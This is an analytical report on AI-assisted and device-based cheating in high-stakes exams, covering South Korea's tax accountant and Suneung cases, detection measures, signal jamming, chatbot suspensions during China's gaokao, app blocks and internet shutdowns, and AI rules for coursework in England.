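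Two invigilators supervised each room. *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다* (이, 2026) reports that the candidate sat in the middle of the second row in April and of the front row in July, and that none of the four invigilators remembered anything suspicious. The exam body had prepared metal detectors and trained its staff to deal with smart glasses. Two days before the confession, it still said it had found nothing unusual in how the exam was run or marked.

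He was exposed after he discussed his scores in a press interview and people online began to ask how anyone could do so well. He got 100 marks in one tax law paper, while the average candidate got 30.

The case proves that a camera and a phone can get past two invigilators a few metres away, but it doesn't show how often that happens. A candidate caught cheating in April would not have become the top scorer, so any case of a top scorer who cheated is one in which the checks failed.

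Police wanted to hold the man before trial, partly because some of the devices he had handed in were damaged. A Seoul court refused on 3 December because it saw little risk that he would flee or destroy evidence, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating* (2026). He is suspected of obstructing official duties and has confessed, but no court has yet convicted him.

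According to *"증거인멸 우려 적어" 세무사 수석, 구속 피했다* (김, 2026), another Seoul court had ordered the detention of a different candidate the day before. That candidate is accused of trying to use AI in essay-based entrance tests at three universities. In late November the education ministry told parliament that 14 universities had held their own entrance tests since the Suneung without catching anyone using a smart device. The two reports may concern different tests, but after the tax accountant exam, the lack of detections is weak evidence that nobody cheated.

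### Four days to prepare for the Suneung

Until the confession, the ministry's plan for the Suneung (officially the CSAT in English) had been modest. It would send one person trained to recognise smart glasses to each of the 1,312 exam sites and would not use radio detectors (Jung, 2026, *AI smart glasses test Korea's ability to prevent CSAT cheating*). On Monday 16 November, three days before the exam, the prime minister held an emergency meeting about a tougher plan (Bahk, 2026, *Gov't seeks to block public Wi-Fi at college entrance test sites*). The education minister told lawmakers the same day that staff would inspect every pair of glasses. Some lawmakers wanted to postpone the exam, but he said that would disrupt candidates even more (Stan, 2026, *South Korea checks every pair of glasses after AI cheating scandal*).

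On exam day, the government added about 8,400 people to its 75,000 invigilators, or six or seven per site. Some 1,800 dealt with smart devices and 6,600 watched the corridors, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *'AI커닝' 우려 속 55만 수험생 수능…부정행위 차단에 사활(종합)* (2026). Invigilators inspected glasses, put stickers over the buttons on candidates' clothes in case one was a camera, and kept all bags in the corridor. They were also told to watch for unusual movements around sleeves and collars. Public Wi-Fi around the sites was turned off the evening before.

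In the most unusual measure, the government sent three emergency alerts to the whole country to expose any phone a candidate had kept. These alerts normally warn the public of disasters and sound loudly even on muted phones.

The next day, The Korea Times reported 54 cases found through the alerts, 52 found in other ways and five candidates caught using a device. The table combines these figures with an interim count of 98 cases from the first four of the day's five periods, reported in *98 CSAT test-takers caught in cheating crackdown* (Jung, 2026).

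| Measure | Devices it can find | Cases officials credited to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at 8:30 am, before the first paper | Phones | 31 |
| Alert at 2:21 pm, just after the English paper | Phones | 11 |
| Alert at 2:57 pm, during the Korean history paper | Phones | 12 (7 in the interim count) |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth monitoring | Anything that is transmitting | 2 in the interim count, no final figure |
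| Inspection of glasses | Smart glasses | No separate figure; one smart-glasses case in the whole exam |
| Button stickers and watching sleeves and collars | Small cameras | No separate figure; one camera case in the whole exam |

Signal monitoring found far fewer cases than some reports of the final count imply. The English report gives Wi-Fi detection as an example of the "other methods" behind the 52 cases, which could suggest that it found many of them. The Korean report, 고 (2026), in *교육부 "수능 전자기기 부정행위 총 111건 적발"*, doesn't mention Wi-Fi. In the interim count, monitoring had found two of the 44 people in that category. Eight more cases joined the category overnight, so monitoring found at most ten.

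Of the five people caught using devices, one had allegedly used smart glasses, one a small camera with wireless earphones, and three had used phones, two of them in toilets. The ministry then reviewed the evidence and filed criminal complaints against six candidates on 23 November. According to 곽 (2026), in *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배*, three had allegedly photographed questions in a toilet, one had used a phone in the exam room, and one had photographed questions with a small camera. The sixth complaint was for possessing smart glasses, although officials had first said the candidate used them. None of these descriptions shows that AI supplied any answers.

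### Did cheating with devices really triple?

Officials had found 474 violations of all kinds by 25 November, up from 279 the year before, according to the final figures in Xinhua's *Cheating cases in S. Korea's college entrance exam surge nearly 70 pct* (2026). Those involving smart devices had risen from 31 to 112. Much of the increase probably came from stricter supervision.

*올해 수능 부정행위 지난해보다 70% 증가했다* (서, 2026) lists the other violations. Candidates kept writing after time was up in 127 cases and broke the answer-sheet rules of the fourth period in another 127. Simpler electronic devices were involved in 51 cases, and 57 were of other kinds, such as ignoring an invigilator's instructions. Excluding smart devices, the total rose 46%, from 248 to 362. Invigilators were probably enforcing the rules more strictly, since AI doesn't cause violations such as writing after time is up.

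If smart-device cases had risen by the same 46%, there would have been about 45. Adding the 54 cases found through the alerts, which were new to the exam, gives 99. That leaves only about 13 of the 112 cases to be explained by more candidates carrying devices or by the extra staff looking for them. This estimate is rough because invigilators might have found some of the phones without the alerts. Still, the figures are weak evidence of a surge in AI cheating.

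The detection figures are also weak evidence of how many candidates cheated. The rate of one case for every 5,000 applicants covers only people who were detected, most of whom had only possessed a device. Some of the alarms came from bags in the corridor, according to *"삐~" 수능 재난문자에 49명 걸렸다…어떻게 되나* (김, 2026). A phone in a bag can't help anyone during a paper, though its owner might reach it in a break. The people detected must therefore include both forgetful and dishonest candidates, in unknown proportions.

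The number of undetected users is even less certain. Invigilators caught five users. If they caught one in five, there were about 25 in total, and if they caught one in a hundred, there were about 500. The published data give no basis for choosing between these figures. Park (2026), in *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears*, reported that the education minister said before the exam that he couldn't guarantee to detect all AI cheating.

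Counting catches also undervalues any measure that deters people. A candidate who hears about the button stickers may leave a camera at home, and the count won't include that success. The ministry could instead send testers with hidden devices into a mock exam and count how many get through. If invigilators caught 20 out of 50, the true detection rate would probably be between about 26% and 54%. Even that imprecise estimate would be far more informative than the 111 cases.

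### Making better use of the alerts

The alerts cost very little and found almost half of the cases, but they work only on phones. Smart glasses, small cameras and earpieces usually have no mobile connection of their own, so the alerts can detect only the phone they depend on.

The government announced the 8:30 alert in advance and said that more would follow without warning. The two later alerts exposed 23 phones. Reports don't explain why those phones weren't found at 8:30, but the result supports repeating the alert at unpredictable times. Cheats have to turn a phone on to use it, and surprise alerts make that risky all day.

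The alerts could be timed to disturb honest candidates less. The one at 2:57 interrupted a paper for everyone, while the one at 2:21 came just after the English paper had finished. Sending the later alerts only between papers would avoid the interruption but make them easier to predict.

An even better change would be to use the first alert as a reminder. Candidates could lose their results for keeping a phone past the start of the first paper. If the alert sounded before then, someone who had forgotten a phone in a coat pocket could still hand it in without a penalty. Anyone whose phone sounded later would have a much weaker excuse. The number of violations would fall, which might look like failure, but the remaining cases would be more serious.

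A nationwide alert also disturbs about 50 million people who are not taking an exam. If governments often send alerts for non-emergencies, people may start to ignore them in a real emergency. Once a year is probably acceptable, but an exam body that runs tests every month would need another method.

### Can invigilators recognise smart glasses?

In a poll released in October by the Korean Teachers and Education Workers Union, 82.3% of the middle and high school teachers surveyed said smart glasses would be hard to spot under the ministry's supervision rules. Teachers supervise these exams, so their opinion matters, but the poll measured their confidence, not how often they would spot the glasses. It also came before the government decided to check every pair.

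One specialist per site can't check every pair of glasses alone. An average site had about 420 applicants. If half of them wear glasses, spending 30 seconds on each pair would take an hour and three quarters. In practice, the specialist provides a second opinion. Under the ministry's procedure, an invigilator who becomes suspicious before a paper asks the candidate to put the glasses on the desk, and the specialist then inspects them. If the suspicion arises during the paper, the specialist inspects them after it ends. Waiting avoids interrupting an honest candidate, and a cheat gains little from the delay because the exam body can still void the result.

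The smart-glasses case at the Suneung suggests that a candidate's behaviour can reveal cheating even when the glasses look ordinary. According to 박, the candidate reportedly copied numbers onto the maths answer sheet without working anything out, went to the toilet twice and kept reaching for the frames. An invigilator became suspicious and asked for the glasses after the paper, and the candidate handed over an ordinary pair. Checking only the pair the candidate was wearing would not have been enough, because the candidate had two.

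In a similar case in June 2024, Turkish police arrested a university entrance exam candidate who had allegedly used a hidden camera connected to AI software and an earpiece to hear the answers. Reuters reported that the candidate's suspicious behaviour led to the arrest, and that police also detained an alleged helper. Even with AI to solve the questions, setting up the equipment may have taken two people. As in South Korea, the candidate had to act strangely at some point to get the questions to the software.

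Invigilator training should cover how candidates behave as well as what smart glasses look like. An invigilator can notice that someone finished a page of difficult maths with no working, or that a candidate looks at every page from the same angle before writing. Neither is proof of cheating, since some honest people do calculations in their heads and many fiddle with their glasses, but either is a reason to keep the rough work and look more closely after the exam.

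Invigilators also need to feel safe challenging a candidate. Disturbing an honest teenager during such an important exam may lead to an angry parent or a lawsuit, so it is easier to ignore suspicious behaviour. 곽 reported that after the exam the ministry promised to take over responsibility for unfair complaints and lawsuits against invigilators and to improve their pay. These measures may improve detection as much as another hour of training would, and they cost less than most equipment.

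Other candidates might also notice cheating, because they sit closer than the invigilators. South Korean politicians have discussed a reward of 100 million won for people who report cheating, though one lawmaker passed on concerns that it would encourage immoral attitudes in students. Candidates also compete for the same places, so some would have a reason to accuse a strong rival, and watching others would take time away from their own exam. A free and confidential way to report cheating after the exam would be safer than a reward.

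### Metal detectors at the entrance

South Korea made only limited use of metal detectors in 2026, but the ministry plans to use them at the entrances to exam sites in future. A metal detector creates a changing magnetic field and senses how nearby metal disturbs it. A phone contains enough metal to stand out. As a teacher told Jung, smart glasses are much harder to find this way because ordinary glasses often have metal frames, hinges or screws.

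Screening 420 candidates at the entrance for ten seconds each would take 70 minutes with one metal detector and a little over 23 with three, not counting further checks for people whose belts or dental braces set it off. The Suneung takes place in November, so the exam body would have to open the doors earlier or accept a queue in the cold.

The best place for a metal detector is the entrance, where it can find phones before anyone has broken a rule. A candidate who forgot about a phone can hand it over and go in. South Korea punished such candidates in 2026 after finding their phones too late. Checks at the entrance would also leave fewer phones in the building when the first paper starts, so alerts and signal monitoring would pick up fewer phones that nobody was using to cheat.

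China already relies heavily on checks at the door. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that exam authorities in several provinces tightened security at gaokao sites in 2026 and banned smart glasses, with violations treated as cheating. Many Chinese sites have also used walk-through security gates in recent years, so South Korea's plan would bring it closer to the Chinese system. But without counts like South Korea's, nobody outside the Chinese exam authorities can compare how much their entry checks find. The gates also have the same difficulty detecting glasses as any other metal detector.

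### Detecting radio signals

A radio detector picks up the signals that a device sends. It is suited to finding smart glasses and wireless earphones, which normally use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It could also find glasses connected to a phone that runs an AI model locally, because the two devices still have to exchange pictures and answers.

It is hard to find out who has the device. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth pass through classroom walls, so a signal might come from a teacher's phone, a neighbouring flat or the exam's own equipment. An invigilator can walk along the rows with a detector to find where the signal is strongest. In open space, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so a detector two metres from a device receives 16 times as much power as one eight metres away. Walls and metal desks reflect the signal and make the readings less precise. When candidates sit close together, the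 detector may narrow the source to several desks but not to one person.

This may help explain why the monitoring staff found so few devices. Perhaps there were few to find, or the staff detected signals they couldn't trace. The figures don't include unexplained signals, which the ministry should count next time. The equipment needs to improve if staff picked up hundreds of signals and traced two, but it may be working fairly well if they picked up only a handful.

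Choi Eun-ok, the acting education minister, told parliament on 27 November that technology to detect smart glasses was close to commercial use, but that radio detectors needed further development. The ministry is basing its schedule on the date of the 2027 exam. It expects regional offices to need about 40 billion won for metal detectors, radio detectors and related equipment, or roughly 30 million won per site and 72,000 won per candidate. If the equipment lasts five years, the annual cost falls to about 14,500 won per candidate, and schools could also use it for other exams.

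A country like South Korea can afford that if the detectors work. The ministry should first try several models in real classrooms, with testers carrying devices in some rooms and none in others, and record both misses and false alarms. Buying the equipment for all 1,312 sites before such a trial would be risky. The smart glasses on sale in November 2027 may also differ from those available when the ministry signs the contract.

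### Searches and toilet visits

A careful hand search could find devices that the detectors miss, but invigilators in South Korea cannot search a candidate's belongings without consent. Many of the measures in 2026 therefore did not involve a search. For example, an invigilator can ask for a candidate's glasses, cover a button or put a bag in the corridor. Officials also thought thermal cameras were unlikely to be used because of privacy concerns, and the law bans signal jamming.

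An exam body could make consent to a search a condition of sitting the exam. It would have to tell candidates this when they register and have a procedure for those who refuse, perhaps a seat in a separate room with closer supervision. Consent is not very free if refusing means waiting a year for the next exam, and most Suneung candidates are teenagers. Staff of the same sex as the candidate should carry out any body search, in private and with another adult present.

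Searching everybody would also be slow. At one minute per candidate, the six or seven extra people at an average site would need more than an hour. Searching one candidate in ten, chosen at random, would take them about six minutes. If the search were thorough enough to find the device, a cheat would then face at least a 10% chance of being caught this way, on top of the other risks. Random selection also means that nobody has to feel accused.

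Toilets deserve more attention than public discussion of smart glasses gives them. Three of the six criminal complaints after the Suneung were about photographing questions there. A candidate in a cubicle is out of sight for several minutes and can use an ordinary phone.

A metal detector at the toilet door would be fairer than banning toilet visits, which would be cruel to candidates who are ill, menstruating or nervous. If one candidate in 20 leaves the room during a paper, an average site would have to scan 21 people, which its corridor staff can easily manage. Scanning candidates on the way in stops them from taking in a phone to photograph the questions, while scanning on the way back finds the phone only after the questions may have been sent out. Invigilators should also note the time of each visit and make sure that no question paper leaves the room.

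### A light or a sound on recording devices

South Korean officials have discussed requiring manufacturers to make smart glasses flash or beep in use, so that invigilators would not have to tell them from ordinary glasses by sight. There is a precedent in phones sold in South Korea, which have long made a shutter sound when they take a picture, to discourage secret photography.

A signal of this kind would catch careless people wearing ordinary smart glasses, but it would do less against determined cheats. A Korean rule would cover products made for the Korean market, but one of the TOEIC candidates wore a model that was not yet on sale there. The tax accountant candidate did not use smart glasses. Miniature cameras come from many small makers, and a government would struggle to inspect them all.

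The idea is still worth pursuing because people in changing rooms, hospitals and meetings also want to know when somebody's glasses are recording them, so exam bodies would not have to justify the rule alone. They should treat it as a small extra protection that may arrive in several years, and they should not cut any invigilators because of it.

### Honest candidates with glasses and medical devices

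Checks on glasses affect many candidates, nearly all of them innocent. If 270,000 Suneung candidates wear glasses and invigilators wrongly suspect one in 200, they will stop 1,350 honest people. By comparison, officials reported one smart-glasses case. A specialist can clear most of those stopped within a minute, but the interruption comes just before an exam they have spent years preparing for. A teacher Jung interviewed worried that a momentary loss of composure could affect the result.

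One student in Seoul told Park that he was anxious about his ordinary horn-rimmed glasses and had heard of others switching to metal frames. Another said the rules had changed so often that week that he didn't know what to pack. The government had allowed only graphite pencils and had advised against clothes with buttons. In Guangdong, students sitting university exams reported more thorough checks on black-framed glasses, according to Global Times.

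Some of this burden was avoidable. An exam body can publish its rules on glasses and clothing months in advance and not change them afterwards. Suneung candidates visit their exam site the day before, so staff could inspect any unusual frames then and record the harmless ones. On the morning of the exam, staff would only have to confirm that the candidate was wearing the same pair. Staff should never take away someone's prescription glasses during a paper unless they can provide a replacement, because leaving a candidate unable to read the questions is itself a punishment.

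Medical devices are a harder problem because a candidate may depend on one, which makes a total ban on electronics impossible. Hearing aids are small speakers worn in the ear, and many modern ones connect to phones by Bluetooth. Continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear on the skin, often send readings to a phone every few minutes. Both may set off a radio detector, and an insulin pump may set off a metal detector.

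Candidates should be able to register such a device before the exam with a doctor's letter. The exam body should verify the letters, since the false disability claims in Nigeria's UTME showed that some cheats will exploit an exemption. On exam day, staff can check the device against its registered description and turn off wireless functions the candidate doesn't need. If a glucose monitor needs a phone, an invigilator can keep the phone within range but out of the candidate's reach, and respond if the alarm sounds.

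## Cutting off phone signals, the internet and AI services

Searches at the door will miss some devices, but most of these are useless to a candidate if they can't send or receive anything. An exam body can jam phone signals at the site, AI companies can suspend some functions during the exam, and a government can block an app or shut down the whole internet. There is little evidence that any of these measures reduces cheating, and each leaves candidates at least one way around it.

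| Measure | AI on a company's servers | AI running on a phone | Human helper outside | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming at the exam site | Blocked | Blocked only if the phone needs a wireless link to glasses or an earpiece, and the jammer covers it | Blocked | People near the site |
| AI companies suspend functions | Blocked on the services that take part | Not blocked | Not blocked | Everyone who uses those functions |
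| Government blocks a messaging app | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked on that app only | Everyone who uses the app |
| Government shuts down the internet | Blocked | Not blocked | Ordinary calls may still work | Almost everyone |

### Jamming at the exam site

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that phones use, so a nearby phone can't pick out the signal from the mast. India's NTA deployed 51,311 jammers from two state-owned electronics companies for the NEET-UG retest on 21 June 2026 (NDTV, 2026). That was nine or ten for each of the 5,440 centres, or about one for every two exam rooms. The NTA also tested them in a nationwide drill the day before, according to News On AIR's *National Testing Agency to conduct NEET-UG re-examination in India and abroad* (2026).

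Whether a jammer works depends on how strong its signal is at the phone compared with the mast's. Suppose a 20-watt mast is 1 km from a school and a 1-watt jammer is 20 metres from the candidate. Because signal power falls with the square of the distance, the phone receives 125 times as much power from the jammer as from the mast. If the mast is only 200 metres away, the jammer's signal is just five times as strong, and a thick wall between the jammer and the phone could cancel that advantage. A more powerful jammer would overcome the wall but disrupt more neighbours' phones. With the mast 1 km away, even the 1-watt jammer would match its signal about 220 metres from the jammer, although buildings would shorten that range.

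Jamming would not have prevented either of the recent NEET-UG leaks, because candidates had the answers before they reached the exam centre in 2024, and allegedly in 2026. Jamming would have been more useful against help sent to candidates during an exam, as was alleged in Telangana in 2023. Jammers don't record the messages they block, so nobody can tell how many candidates at the retest would otherwise have received help.

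Jammers also stop people from calling an ambulance on a mobile phone. The NTA had arranged for ambulances at its centres, and each centre had 40 to 50 security staff on average, so help for candidates was close by. Neighbours might not have been able to call for help in an emergency. Every centre that uses jammers should have a landline, warn nearby residents and switch the jammers off as soon as the paper ends.

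Jamming can also disrupt the exam itself. The retest was on paper, but it relied on face authentication and on video from 138,560 cameras, which officials watched remotely. Cabled equipment keeps working near a jammer, while anything that depends on mobile data or Wi-Fi may fail. A computer-based test should be able to run normally if the computers are wired to a server in the building, but a centre that connects them by Wi-Fi could lose contact with candidates' machines mid-exam. Exam bodies that want to use jammers during computer-based tests should run a full mock exam with the jammers on. A candidate whose glucose monitor sends readings to a phone would need a room outside the jammers' range.

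South Korean law bans jamming, so staff at the Suneung monitored Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals instead. In 2026, emergency alerts went off on 54 phones and exposed them. Jamming would have prevented this, because the alerts need a working mobile network.

Jordan has tried a gentler method. In 2025 it blocked nine messaging apps on a few mobile masts near exam centres for about 90 minutes a day, just before exams began, according to the digital rights group Access Now (2025). Calls and text messages still worked, so people could reach an ambulance, but a helper could also ring a candidate. The timing suggests that the regulator was more worried about leaks than about help during the exam.

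### What Chinese chatbots refused during the gaokao

Suspending AI functions blocks AI answers without cutting off the phone network. China's main AI companies did this during exam hours from 7 to 10 June 2025, but their restrictions differed. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi stopped recognising any photos, as Ding reported, while Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised ordinary pictures but would not answer questions from a test paper. Another Alibaba app, Quark, closed its question-answering service but kept general image recognition, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). DeepSeek told users that its features were unavailable at certain hours.

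These blocks were so broad that Doubao refused to answer a question even when a user insisted it had nothing to do with an exam, TechSpot reported. The app could not verify this. To refuse only the day's real gaokao questions, a company would need the paper in advance, and giving it to half a dozen companies would create a much bigger risk than the chatbots do. The companies therefore have to block either everything that looks like an exam question or every photo.

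The companies planned similar restrictions for 2026. On 29 May the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the major platforms would block photo recognition and explanations during exam hours, again from 7 to 10 June, but still answer everyday questions. Homework apps for schoolchildren would also restrict question-answering, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026).

It is unclear who asked for the suspensions. In 2025 Doubao cited "relevant requirements", which suggests an instruction from outside the company, but none of the firms made an official statement, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025). On 26 May 2026, less than two weeks before the exam, Baidu and iFlytek told a Chinese news outlet that they had received no instructions. Doubao's customer service said it was still waiting for official notices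 but expected to suspend photo-based problem-solving. Three days later, CCTV said that every platform it had contacted would impose controls. Several ministries had also met that spring and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating. Officials may have given informal instructions, or the companies may have guessed what officials wanted.

University students felt the effects because they used the same apps for their own work. One complained on the social network Weibo about having to download ChatGPT again to upload pictures. A gaokao candidate, or someone helping one, could also have downloaded ChatGPT.

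There is no public evidence that the suspensions prevented any cheating. They applied to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and gaokao sites already had signal jammers and AI-monitored cameras. Some Chinese internet users asked why the restrictions were needed when security was already so strict. Others replied that devices had become too easy to hide and AI too fast for the old methods.

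The companies could help settle this argument by counting the photos they refused during exam hours and, once the paper was public, checking how many showed that day's questions. If there were only ten among 12.9 million candidates, the suspensions would hardly be worth the trouble, whereas ten thousand would mean that checks at exam hall entrances were failing badly. The companies would need to record only the time of each photo and whether it matched a question, not the user's name.

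### Who can get round a suspension

An organised ring can avoid a suspension fairly easily. It can use a foreign service, or rent a private server and run an open-weight model that no company can switch off. Alibaba and DeepSeek publish such models, so a ring could run a version of Qwen even while the Qwen app is blocking exam questions. It could also pay human experts instead, as the Hazaribagh ring did in 2024.

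A lone candidate with a hidden camera and a free app has fewer alternatives. Most phones lack the memory to run the open-weight model that did well on the Suneung maths paper, and setting up a private server takes some skill. In the earlier example, cheating was worthwhile only if it worked at least 45% of the time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a suspension lowers an amateur's chance of success from 60% to 40%. Cheating would then no longer be worthwhile for that person. The best argument for suspensions is that they hinder people who could not have cheated this way before AI, even though they barely affect the older cheating trade.

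Cutting off AI services during an exam is unusually easy to organise in China, because a handful of domestic companies run the popular chatbots, the same regulators oversee them all, and nearly 13 million candidates sit the exam on the same few days. An exam body whose candidates mainly use foreign chatbots would have to persuade companies over which it has much less power.

Those companies would also face requests from many exam bodies. If 100 countries each asked for ten exam days a year, nearly three would have a suspension on an average day. No company would turn off a function worldwide for that, so it would have to work out which country each user was in, and would sometimes get it wrong. Long exams would also need longer suspensions. Nigeria's 2026 UTME was due to run for a week, and a suspension covering every session would take up most of each working day.

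The number of bystanders per candidate also matters. About one person in 110 in China sits the gaokao, while about one in 640 in India sits NEET-UG. A national suspension for NEET-UG would therefore inconvenience almost six times as many people per candidate as one for the gaokao, although it would need to last only one afternoon.

### India's block on Telegram

Blocking a messaging app targets people who sell questions and answers, but it doesn't affect AI services. In the week before the NEET-UG retest, India's government blocked Telegram until 22 June and ordered it to disable message editing until 30 June. According to News On AIR's *Govt bans App Telegram till culmination of NEET UG re-exams 2026* (2026), the NTA said that cheating rackets were using the app to defraud candidates, and that people had allegedly misused the editing feature to fabricate claims of leaks after an exam. Someone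 can post a harmless message before the exam and replace it with the real questions afterwards, so that the original date makes it look like a leak.

Telegram challenged the block in court, saying it had already removed more than 900 links to unlawful exam material. Two days before the exam, the Delhi High Court dismissed the challenge and held that the measures were proportionate (Fatimah, *India*, 2026). Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had called the restriction disproportionate and ineffective (The Online Citizen, *India temporarily blocks Telegram ahead of NEET-UG re-examination*, 2026). The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, called it "a band aid solution" (The Wire, *Government Blocks Telegram App Till June 22 Over NEET-UG Re-Test*, 2026).

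Republic World's *India Blocks Telegram to Protect NEET Re-Test* reported that the app at first still worked for millions of people after the order. The order also left out WhatsApp, India's dominant messaging app, which had carried images of the stolen paper in 2024. The government was right that even fake papers harm the candidates who pay for them, but a seller can move to another app in minutes, while ordinary users lose access to their messages for a week. Disabling the editing of old messages was a better idea, since it removed one trick and barely affected honest users.

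Kenya has also blocked Telegram nationwide during its secondary school exams, three years in a row according to Access Now's *Tell governments* (2026). Its 2026 exams ran for about a month, so blocking Telegram throughout would have been far more disruptive than India's block.

### Internet shutdowns in Iraq, Syria and Sudan

Several governments go further and disconnect nearly everyone. Iraq and Syria accounted for 85% of exam-related shutdowns in 2024 (Kreitem, 2025, *Iraq and Syria Account for 85 Percent of Exam-Related Internet Shutdowns*). Access Now counted 51 shutdowns in Iraq between late May and mid-September 2025, 35 of them nationwide and 16 regional. Syria had 11 nationwide shutdowns in six weeks, affecting both mobile and broadband users. Access Now's later total for all countries in 2025 was only 11 because it counted each exam period once, however many times the connection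 went down.

Network measurements confirm that the practice continued in 2026. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) identifies ten shutdowns in Sudan between 13 and 23 April, each lasting about three and a half hours. It uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites and can detect when a country's traffic collapses and recovers. The dates match the secondary school certificate exams, which more than 564,000 students were sitting. The shutdowns totalled about 35 hours in a country at war, where people use the internet to find safety and aid.

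Ohlsen also lists three Iraqi shutdowns in June of about 90 minutes each. The list is partial, and the non-profit Internet Society (2026) recorded another shutdown on 20 May, at the start of a round of eight exams. By 26 August the government had shortened the shutdowns to 50 minutes (6:20 to 7:10 a.m.), with 15 exams scheduled up to 12 September.

Iraq's Education Ministry says it wants to prevent both leaks and electronic cheating, but early-morning shutdowns are much better suited to preventing leaks. The Internet Society reports that the communications minister has promised a digital system to replace the central distribution of papers, which he says would make the shutdowns unnecessary. A cut that protects papers on their way to schools does not stop students from using smart glasses later in the morning. Sudan's longer cuts cover the exam itself, so they could block an online AI, but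 not a model stored on a phone.

Leaks have continued in countries that use shutdowns. APC, an association of digital-rights groups, carried an older statement saying that questions still leaked and offline cheating was widespread. Critics quoted in Shafaq News' *Iraq’s reduced internet shutdown during exams sparks debate over effectiveness* (2026) say the leaks come from inside official institutions. A shutdown on exam morning can't prevent a leak that happened the day before. Access Now says there is no evidence that shutdowns work. It campaigns against them, but Cloudflare's *Q3 2023 Internet disruption summary* (2023) also said it was unclear whether they reduce cheating.

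Shutdowns may have prevented some leaks even though others still happened. Jordan could offer a rough test, since it had no reported blocks in 2023 and brought them back in 2024. Its exam body could compare cheating cases and leaks from those two years and publish the result.

### What a shutdown costs everyone else

The cost of exam shutdowns in Iraq is uncertain. Shafaq News cites an estimate of nearly $951 million for one week, but that was for the near-total shutdown during the October 2019 protests. That averages about $5.7 million an hour. At that rate, the 15 cuts planned for August and September 2026 would cost about $71 million. The real figure is probably much lower, because the cuts take place at 6:30 a.m., when few businesses are busy.

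Shutdowns can also delay help in an emergency. In 2024, a woman and her three children died in a fire near Damascus, Syria, after an exam shutdown delayed reports to the fire brigade, according to Access Now's *Why #NoExamShutdown should be every country’s class motto* (2024). This can happen even when ordinary phone calls still work, because many people now use messaging apps to call for help.

Access Now argues that exam shutdowns violate freedom of expression and access to information, and that they are disproportionate under international human-rights law. Governments reply that they are protecting the fairness of the exam. That is a legitimate aim, and students who can't afford leaked papers benefit most from it. But a proportionate measure must also work, and no less harmful measure should be able to achieve the same result. Iraq has about 47 million people and had some 900,000 candidates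 in its 2025 intermediate exams, so a national shutdown disconnects roughly 50 people for every candidate. That is hard to justify when the country's communications minister himself says that a better way of delivering papers would make shutdowns unnecessary.

Algeria has moved towards narrower restrictions. It began nationwide shutdowns in 2016, after exam questions leaked online, but by 2025 it was mostly blocking messaging apps during exam hours, and many people noticed little or no disruption. In 2026 it restricted the internet in and around exam centres, according to *خبراء لسبوتنيك* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic. Euronews' *امتحانات بلا حجب* (2026) reported that some Arab states had begun replacing shutdowns with technical alternatives that year because of the economic losses. Local restrictions harm fewer people but are harder to detect from outside, so a fall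 in recorded shutdowns may overstate the improvement.

A better delivery system does not guarantee that shutdowns will end. Syria's education ministry adopted encrypted delivery of exam papers in 2021, yet the government was still imposing shutdowns four years later. A shutdown could also stop an exam from starting if schools need the internet that morning to receive the paper or its decryption key, unless the exam body has a private network or sends everything before the cut.

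## Protecting coursework marks from AI-written work

Candidates do much of their coursework at home, over weeks, with internet access, so searches and signal jammers can't protect it. A candidate can cheat without a hidden camera, an accomplice or a leaked paper, so the school has to judge from the finished work whether the candidate wrote it.

### Why some grades include coursework

England's main national qualifications are GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, usually taken at 18. Four exam boards run them under a government regulator, Ofqual. The boards' joint body, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), writes the common rules. Regulators accept coursework only where nothing else can validly assess essential knowledge and skills, according to JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)* (2026). In A level geography, for example,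 each candidate must define a question and investigate it independently, which would be very hard in a timed exam.

Little coursework remains in England after Conservative governments cut it, but long essays still make up 20% of A levels in history and English (Booth, 2026, *Scrapping essays over AI fears 'never off the table', says Ofqual boss*). If a candidate whose own essay deserves 60% hands in an AI essay worth 90%, their overall mark rises by six percentage points, enough to move many candidates over a grade boundary.

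Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, is mainly concerned about long writing done without supervision. He told Booth that he was less worried about art made with paint and pens in front of a teacher. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), he wrote that teachers now look for an uncharacteristic style, unexpectedly good work and essays that are much longer than expected. Teachers can spot the first two signs only if they know how the student normally writes. If the student has always used AI for homework, only work done in class can show them this.

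Ireland has been giving coursework more weight. In the Leaving Certificate, its school-leaving exam, subjects revised from September 2025 include a project or investigation worth at least 40% of the marks. Teachers' unions objected, partly because of AI. At a weight of 40%, the same 30-point advantage would add 12 points to the overall mark.

### What candidates and teachers have to sign

JCQ normally allows candidates to use AI for research and planning in coursework. They may work at home if the school is confident that the result is their own. They may not use AI translation to produce the work they submit. JCQ's *Information for candidates Non-examination assessments* (2026) requires anyone who uses AI to name the tool, give the date and acknowledge the tool's own sources. Candidates must also hand in their prompts and the AI's answers, as screenshots or in another non-editable format,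 with a short explanation of how they used them.

Candidates who acknowledge using AI stay within the rules but earn no marks for the work it did. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) tells markers not to reward candidates for anything AI did for them. A candidate who admits copying a paragraph from a chatbot therefore gets no credit for it, while one who hides the copying keeps the marks unless somebody notices. This is fair to other candidates, but it gives a dishonest candidate no reason to admit using AI.

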